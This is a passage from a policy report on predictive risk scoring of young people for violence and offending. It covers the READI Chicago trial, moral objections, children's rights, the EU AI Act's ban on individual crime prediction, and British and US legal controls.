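All participants were at least 18, and their average age was 25. Bhatt and colleagues explain that the trial was limited to adults because men aged 18 and over made up 87% of shooting victims, a full-time job might have drawn teenagers out of school, and most existing programmes already served young people. The trial is therefore only indirect evidence about children.

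The programme offered up to 18 months of work, starting with tasks such as cleaning parks for $11 an hour. Participants also had cognitive behavioural therapy three mornings a week, where they learned to notice the thoughts that come before a violent reaction and practised responding differently. Outreach workers helped them deal with problems such as homelessness and disputes with rivals.

An algorithm picked some of the men for the programme from police records of arrests and victimization, outreach workers recommended others whom they knew or had heard about, and a smaller group came from jail or parole. The men selected were clearly in danger, since the control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 men over 20 months.

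READI had no detectable effect on the main measure of success, an average of three outcomes. Arrests for shootings and homicides, one of the three, were 65% lower among participants than among comparable men in the control group, but the researchers could not rule out chance after adjusting for having tested three outcomes. Participants also had 12% fewer shooting and homicide victimizations and 11% more arrests for other serious violence, but both estimates were too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

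The results differed sharply between the two largest groups.

| | Chosen by algorithm | Chosen by outreach workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of involvement in gun violence within 18 months | 14% | 9% |
| Started the programme | 37% | 78% |
| Effect on arrests for shootings and homicides | No clear effect | 79% fewer |
| Effect on shooting and homicide victimizations | No clear effect | 43% fewer |

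The men the outreach workers chose had lower predicted risks than those the algorithm chose, but in the control group they were involved in gun violence about as often. The workers evidently knew things that police records did not contain, such as who was in a current feud. They also said they looked for men who were ready to change.

The outreach result is encouraging, and the researchers had planned in advance to compare the groups. But the results for the men the algorithm picked are not a fair test of how well the programme works for them, because most never started it. Many were hard to find. With so few participants, the trial could have missed even a substantial benefit.

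Bhatt and colleagues also estimate that READI saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, at least four times what it cost. The estimate is large because shootings are costly, but it depends heavily on a few events. A reduction of 2.2 shooting and homicide arrests per 100 participants is only about 15 arrests in the whole trial. This is a good reason to repeat the trial, but a government would be unwise to count on the savings.

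### Predicting victims in order to help them

Some of the same researchers later trained a model on Chicago police records for almost 644,000 people to predict only who would be shot (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022, *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*). Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, nearly 17% were shot within the next 18 months, about 106 times the city's average rate.

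Even so, more than 400 of the 500 were not shot. Police who used the predictions to decide whom to stop would be wrong about all of these people, but if an outreach worker offered each of them a job, many would benefit even though they were not going to be shot. The researchers calculate that a programme that halved the risk for these 500 people would pay for itself if it cost up to $190,900 per person.

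Predicting victims also avoids some of the bias in arrest data. In 2016, Chicago police made arrests in only about 5% of non-fatal shootings, so a model trained on those arrests would mainly predict whom the police catch. Gunshot victims usually go to hospital, and Illinois requires health workers there to report them. Heller and colleagues found that the model's predictions were right on average for each racial group, despite the large number of Black men in police data. They add that this does not make the model fair in every sense, since it can still rank individuals wrongly.

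The model could make predictions only for people with enough recent police contact. That included 78% of the Black men who were later shot, but half or fewer of the victims in other groups. An extensive police record usually puts a Black man at a disadvantage, but here people without a record miss out on help.

The ethical advantage depends on what people do with the names. The first Chicago list also predicted victims, but the police treated people on it as suspects. READI used police data too, but its outreach workers approached the men, who could refuse to take part. To get the same advantage for children, an agency would have to keep the police from using the list for enforcement, which Bristol did not manage with its "victim" scores.

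### Why the people at highest risk may not benefit most

A risk score estimates what will happen to a person without extra help, but not how much the help would change that. Suppose a programme has 100 places, and either of two groups of 100 boys could fill them.

| | Offend without help | Offend with help | Offenders prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk boys | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Medium-risk boys | 15 | 9 | 6 |

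Allocating places by risk score would give every place to the first group, although the programme would prevent three times as many boys in the second group from offending. The programme could be less effective for the high-risk boys if their problems were too serious for it to solve, or if they seldom turned up.

Risk still matters, because a programme cannot prevent offences that were never going to happen. If only two boys in 100 would offend, even a perfect programme would stop only those two. Researchers would also need a very large trial to show that the programme worked, because the difference would be so small.

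The READI trial suggests that selection works best when it combines risk scores with outreach workers' personal knowledge. Among men chosen by outreach workers, violence fell only for those the algorithm also rated above the trial's median risk. There was no such fall among men with similarly high scores who were chosen by the algorithm. These groups were small and the researchers call the analysis exploratory, so designing a programme around it would be premature.

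To select people by expected benefit, an agency would first have to run a trial that included people at different levels of risk, then compare the effects across those levels. Ordinary records can't replace such a trial because they don't show how each child would have done both with and without help.

### Programmes that need no individual score

Agencies can also offer help to a whole school or area, so that a child can take part without anyone predicting that he will become a criminal. In Baltimore, teachers tried the Good Behavior Game with whole classes of six-year-olds, dividing each class into teams and rewarding those that kept the rules. In follow-ups into young adulthood, the benefits were clearest among boys who had been the most aggressive at the start.

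Heller tested summer jobs for teenagers at 13 Chicago schools in violent neighbourhoods. A lottery chose among 1,634 applicants, and those offered a job had 43% fewer arrests for violent crime over the next 16 months than those who were not. The city predicted which schools needed the jobs without having to score individual pupils.

Programmes for whole areas do not always work. *Gun Violence Exposure and the Perceived Need to Carry a Firearm* cites an evaluation of Baltimore's Safe Streets programme that found no evidence of lasting reductions in killings or non-fatal shootings in the neighbourhoods it served. But when researchers in Philadelphia cleaned up randomly chosen vacant lots and planted them with grass, gun violence fell by about 29% around the lots in the poorest neighbourhoods.

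The main argument against universal programmes is that they spend money on many children who would never have offended. In a hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils, 50 of whom would otherwise offend, a model about as accurate as the best ones for first offences might flag 20 pupils, including ten of those 50. If intensive help halved offending among those ten, it would prevent five pupils from offending. A programme for the whole school would also prevent five if it reduced offending by only a tenth, but would have to serve 50 times as many children.

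For the same money, the school could therefore spend 50 times as much on each flagged pupil. That might be worthwhile if anyone had a programme that reliably halved offending among high-risk children. A whole-school programme would have to be cheap per pupil, but it could also reach the 40 future offenders the model missed.

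## Moral arguments and legal limits

A programme for a whole school singles nobody out, so it avoids most of the moral objections to risk scores. Some of those objections would apply even to an accurate score.

### Burdens without an offence

Most people accept that the state may restrict a person's freedom because of something he has done, but are much more wary of restrictions based on what he might do. If police keep stopping a boy because they expect him to offend, he is burdened for an offence he may never commit. He also cannot clear his name, because nobody has accused him of anything specific.

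Defenders can reply that the state already acts on predictions. Judges refuse bail to people they think will commit another offence, and health officials quarantine people who have done nothing wrong. Potential victims have rights too, and the Ministry of Justice points out in its white paper that the victims of children's offending are very often other children.

This reply has some force, but bail and quarantine come with conditions that target lists usually lack. A judge deciding bail needs a criminal charge and hears from the defence. A quarantine normally follows a positive test or a known exposure and lasts a limited time. Unlike an infection, a future offence also depends on a choice the person has yet to make. The reply might justify a brief, reviewable restriction when there is specific evidence that someone is planning serious violence, but it does not justify searching a boy 33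 times in seven months, as police in New South Wales did.

### Judging a child by a group

A score of 30% means that about 30 in 100 children with similar records went on to offend. Critics object that the score doesn't show whether a particular child is more like those 30 or the other 70.

If 100 boys go to a party and 90 of them wreck the house, but nobody knows which 90, each boy is 90% likely to be guilty. No court should convict any of them on that figure alone. Philosophers disagree about why, but one common answer is that the evidence would be the same for a boy who had spent the evening trying to stop the others. Youth risk scores have the same weakness, and the probabilities involved are usually much lower.

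All judgements about people rely on generalisations. A teacher who worries about a pupil who has stopped coming to school is drawing on what happened to other pupils. If using group evidence is disrespectful, then a social worker's hunch is disrespectful too, and it is harder to check than a risk score.

The reply is convincing for offers of help, but much less so for searches and punishment. Doctors rightly offer treatment to patients with a 10% risk of a heart attack, without accusing them of anything. Treating a child as an individual also requires someone to meet him, consider facts that the records leave out, and be free to disregard the score.

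### Poverty and abuse as evidence

Many scores rise when a child is poor, has been abused or has a parent with a criminal record, none of which the child chose. If a higher score leads to closer policing, the state adds to the disadvantage the child already has.

Defenders answer that the same facts are often the best reasons to help. A service that ignored abuse would overlook many of the children who most need help, and leaving out useful facts could also lead it to flag more children wrongly.

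Whether a circumstance that a child didn't choose counts against them depends on what officials do in response. A boy's violent home can be a good reason to offer him counselling, but it is no reason to search his bag. An officer who sees only a single "high risk" score can't tell whether it reflects what the boy did or what somebody did to him.

### The wrong of doing nothing

David Lammy, the British justice secretary, argues in his foreword to the white paper that failing to help can also be wrong. He writes that, growing up in Tottenham in the 1980s, he saw boys drawn into crime without anyone stepping in, and that by the time the state noticed them it was too late. He also cites the inquiry into the murders of three young children in Southport by a 17-year-old whom agencies already knew about.

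If a teacher can see that a boy is hungry and frightened, respect for his privacy would be a poor excuse for leaving him alone. But responding to hunger and fear doesn't require anyone to predict a crime. The argument supports a risk score only if the score finds children whom staff would otherwise miss and effective help is available, and there is little evidence for either. Southport is also a weak example to use in support of prediction, since agencies already knew about the killer and failed in what they did next.

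### Would separating help from policing be enough?

Many of these objections are weaker if a score can lead only to an offer of help that the family may refuse. But agencies would still combine private records, and a child might still feel labelled. A family may not feel free to refuse a social worker who has the power to start a child protection case. The offer is also not really voluntary if staff record a refusal and later treat it as a warning sign.

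Separation is also hard to maintain, as the lists in Bristol and Chicago showed. The British government is now setting up Young Futures Panels to identify vulnerable children. According to the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Youth Justice White Paper Promises Fairness and a Rehabilitative Focus* (2026), the panels are meant to help schools, health services, children's services, community groups and the police work together more closely. Sharing information may protect a child from exploitation, but it also lets officers learn which children other services are worried about.

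Credibly separating the score from enforcement would require a legal ban on using it for that purpose, with a narrow exception for immediate danger. The agency would also have to delete old scores and not record refusals. Even then, separation would not correct bias in the police data used to calculate the score.

### Children's rights

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes several of these arguments legal standards. States must treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration, protect the child's privacy and presume a child accused of an offence innocent. Article 2 also requires them to protect children from discrimination or punishment based on the status or activities of their parents or other relatives. This is directly relevant to any system that sends police to a boy's home because of his brother's record. The Convention also supports the argument for offering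 help, because it obliges states to assist parents and protect children from abuse.

The UN committee that monitors the Convention explains it in "general comments", which are influential but not binding. General Comment 24 (2019), on child justice, favours supporting families to prevent offending and diverting children instead of prosecuting them. It permits diversion only when there is compelling evidence that the child committed the offence, and the child freely admits responsibility and consents. A high score alone meets none of these conditions, so a programme for children selected only by their scores should not be called diversion.

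General Comment 25 (2021), on the digital environment, states that any interference with a child's privacy should have a legal basis and a legitimate purpose, use as little data as possible and be proportionate. Digital surveillance should not be routine, indiscriminate or hidden from the child. The committee also warns that profiling based on biased or partial data can discriminate. A secret score for every child in a city would be very hard to reconcile with these standards.

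These standards can be hard to enforce. The United Kingdom has ratified the Convention, but a family in England usually cannot sue for a breach of it alone. Scotland has made much of it enforceable in domestic law. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data. The ban rests on the principle that people should be judged on what they actually do, according to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*.

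The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the Act bans only some kinds of crime prediction. The ban does not cover systems that forecast where crime will happen, unless the score for a place becomes part of a person's profile. The Act also exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

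The scope of the ban depends heavily on the word "solely", because a police force could try to escape it by adding one trivial fact to a profile. The European Commission says in its guidelines that any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful". The guidelines are not binding, and only the courts can settle what "solely" means.

One example in the guidelines is a police tool that predicts children's future violent and property offending. A child's score can rise because of a sibling, friend or parent. Police then register the children, monitor them and refer them to youth care. The Commission considers such a system likely to be illegal. The Commission names no country, but the example closely resembles the Dutch ProKid system.

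The table applies the ban to the kinds of system covered so far.

| System | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target list compiled by officers, or a simple points formula they wrote | Probably not | Probably not an "AI system" under the Act |
| Machine-learning list that scores children through family and friends | Probably | Close to the Commission's example |
| SAVRY, rated by a trained worker | No | Professional judgement, not AI |
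| Machine-learning reoffending tool that supports a judge after a charge | Probably not | A person assesses verifiable facts about an offence |
| Linked-records model that predicts a first offence | Probably | The child has a profile but no offence |
| Linked-records model that predicts exploitation or school exclusion | Not by this ban | It does not predict an offence by the child |

The ban therefore has some odd gaps. Los Angeles gave people points for being stopped. A formula that simple would probably fall outside the ban because people wrote all its rules, while a more careful statistical model could be illegal. The exemption for tools that predict reoffending is also generous, because a proven theft is a verifiable fact but doesn't establish what the person will do later.

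The ban also depends on what the system predicts, regardless of how the authority uses the result. A council that used a model that predicts first offences only to offer football coaching could still break the law. It might avoid the ban by predicting school exclusion instead. That would be an improvement if the council then helped children stay in school, but it would only change the label if the council passed the same names to the police.

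A second ban, on "social scoring", could apply to some linked-records models. It covers scores that are based on social behaviour or personal characteristics and lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. In the European Commission's example, an agency profiles families to find children at risk and removes children even when their parents have done little more than miss doctors' appointments or get traffic fines. Offering these families parenting help would be much easier to justify.

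### Which EU duties apply at the end of 2026

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Police tools that assess the risk of offending but aren't banned are generally classed as "high-risk". Their developers and users will have to manage risks, check data quality, keep records and put competent people in charge of oversight. Developers must also consider harm to under-18s.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July. They will now apply to tools used in areas such as law enforcement from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

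Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act's high-risk requirements will cover a system already on the market only if somebody substantially modifies it, but that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that introduces a reoffending tool in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged could therefore use it for almost three years without meeting those requirements.

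The amendment may help with bias in the meantime. It lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Developers need such data to compare false positive rates between ethnic groups.

### British data protection law

The AI Act does not bind British public bodies, and Britain has no equivalent. The main controls are in data protection law. Councils follow the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), while police follow Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 when they use data to prevent or investigate crime. Both sets of rules require a lawful and specific purpose, accurate data, and no more data than the purpose needs. An organisation must also assess the impact before it uses data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

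Police have two further duties that are particularly relevant to youth lists. As far as possible, they must separate facts from personal assessments and distinguish suspects and offenders from victims and witnesses. A list that mixes victims with suspects, as the Gangs Matrix did, is hard to reconcile with the second duty.

British law also restricts significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, though Parliament loosened this rule in 2025 for decisions that don't use sensitive data. The rule offers little protection against most youth risk scores, because a person usually makes the final decision. A court might still ask how meaningful the involvement was if an officer simply visited everyone at the top of a list. The EU's highest court went further in 2023, holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. British courts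 do not have to follow that ruling.

Human rights and equality law can fill some of the gaps. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over facial recognition, partly because officers had too much discretion over who went on a watchlist. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to check the software for racial or sex bias. Lawyers could make both arguments against a list of children.

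### The British government's plans

In February 2026 Jake Richards, the minister for youth justice, told The Sunday Times that analytics could identify children who need help to avoid "falling into a life of crime". The Pasco sheriff's office had used almost the same words to describe its list of schoolchildren, though the British plan is at a much earlier stage.

An MP asked how the government would use children's data. Richards said in the Ministry of Justice's written answer, *Crime Prevention* (2026), that the ministry could not yet name the datasets but expected to use records already held by departments, councils and youth justice services. These records might cover education, health and social care. He promised impact assessments and said the programme would not make automated decisions about individual children.

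Richards also expected agencies to share data under laws such as the Digital Economy Act. Agencies that receive data under the Act's powers for improving public services can generally use it only for the purpose for which it was shared, but there is an exception for preventing crime. A promise to use records only for support would therefore need stronger legal backing than the Act provides.

The May white paper commits the government to exploring machine learning but not to building a particular model. The Ministry of Justice says tools should "inform, not replace" professional judgement, and acknowledges the dangers of stigma, bias and unnecessary criminalisation. The ministry may test analytics through a new innovation fund, which has at least £1.5 million for the two years from April 2027 and is also meant to cover other subjects.

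The government's chief safeguard so far is an advisory panel on preventative analytics in youth justice. Under its terms of reference, *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice Advisory Panel* (Ministry of Justice, 2026), the panel suggests and reviews proposals, and must consider whether they are accurate, lawful, fair and in the child's best long-term interests. But the terms give it no power to stop a project, and its members may not disclose unpublished information.

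The Ministry of Justice's *Members appointed to the Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice Advisory Panel* (2026) describes the panel as independent, but Richards chairs it and senior officials sit on it. Having a minister as chair may help the panel's advice reach someone who can act on it, but it also means that the politician promoting the policy leads the body that scrutinises it. The eight volunteers named in June include five academics in law, criminology and related fields. The ministry chose all eight for their professional expertise, and the panel's terms reserve no seat for children or parents.

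At its first meeting, in late June, the panel focused on ethics and whether analytics would be worthwhile. Members objected to describing children in terms of "risk", preferring to speak of needs and strengths. They said that poverty and other inequalities could be signs of unmet need, and they wanted caseworkers, children and families to help design any new methods. They also advised starting with simple methods and making sure the results could be explained to families.

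This is sensible advice, but changing the vocabulary won't achieve much by itself. A "needs score" that used the same police records to predict the same cautions would flag the same children. Predicting a need that a service can meet, such as the lack of a suitable school place, would be a bigger change.

*The youth justice White Paper* (2026), a response by the penal reform charity the Howard League, also criticises the wider policy, warning of a return to a "hyperactive State" that meddles in families' lives. It argues that heavy intervention in the 2000s criminalised many children, and notes that offending by children has since fallen by about 88%. The charity also complains that it is unclear how the government would apply analytics "reasonably". The word in the government's white paper is actually "responsibly", which is no more precise.

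The history is a good reason for caution, although many things could have contributed to the fall in offending. Screening can also reduce intervention. Allen (2026) reports in *Officials* that Connecticut officials credit screening for risks and needs with fewer referrals to juvenile court and more diversion. Their claim would be stronger with a comparison group, and it concerns children who might otherwise go to court. Screening children who have done nothing wrong would instead risk net-widening.

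The Ministry of Justice promised an update at the panel's next meeting, due in autumn 2026. By early December, it appeared not to have published an account of that meeting.

### Controls in the United States

No federal law in the United States resembles the EU's ban, so challenges often rely on the Constitution. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two guarantees as the most relevant. Due process concerns fair procedures, which the paper links to the choice of facts used in a score. Equal protection concerns whether the government treats similar people and different groups alike.

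Both are difficult to use against a police list. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled on a police flyer that named a man as an "active shoplifter" after a charge that was later dropped. It held that damage to his reputation alone did not violate due process. A child may therefore have to show that a list led to something more, such as the home checks in Pasco.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a law's disproportionate effect on one race is relevant to an equal protection claim but does not by itself make the law unconstitutional. Plaintiffs generally need evidence that officials intended to discriminate, which they are unlikely to find in a formula that never mentions race.

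Companies can also keep their formulas secret. Nguyen and colleagues describe a New York case in which an expert could examine COMPAS only under strict confidentiality rules. Some states require more openness. Idaho, for example, requires the data and calculations behind pretrial risk tools to be open to inspection and does not let developers claim trade secrecy.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act gives school records separate protection. Schools that receive federal money generally need a parent's written consent to release a pupil's records, with exceptions for emergencies, school officials and some disclosures to the juvenile justice system. A school can treat a police officer stationed there as a school official, but the officer may use the records only for the school's purposes. Copying pupils' grades into a police list would probably break that condition.

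Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020 unless the city council approves it, and Oakland passed a ban soon afterwards. City bans do not usually bind a county sheriff or a separate school district, so similar bans might not have stopped the projects in Pasco or Ramsey County.

### Where a family could challenge a score

| Where the score is | Possible challenge | Main obstacle |
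|---|---|---|
| British council database | Request the data, ask for corrections, object, or complain to the regulator | The family may not know the score exists |
| British police list | Request the data, complain to the regulator, or ask a court to review the decision | Police can withhold data to protect crime prevention |
| EU police or council system | Complain to the data protection or AI authority, or go to court | Finding out what the score is based on |
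| US court assessment | Contest it at the hearing through a lawyer | The formula may be a trade secret |
| US police list | Sue over what police did because of it | Proving harm beyond a damaged reputation |
| US school record | Ask the school to correct it or complain to the education department | No right to sue under the federal records law |

California is an exception for gang databases. Police there must generally notify a child and a parent before adding the child to a shared database, and the family can contest the decision and then go to court.

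When a court assesses a child, the child usually has a lawyer and a hearing and can often see the report, but a child on a police list may have none of these protections, even if he has never committed an offence. In most places, the family's first practical step is to ask in writing which agencies hold a score or list entry, what records it came from and who has received it.
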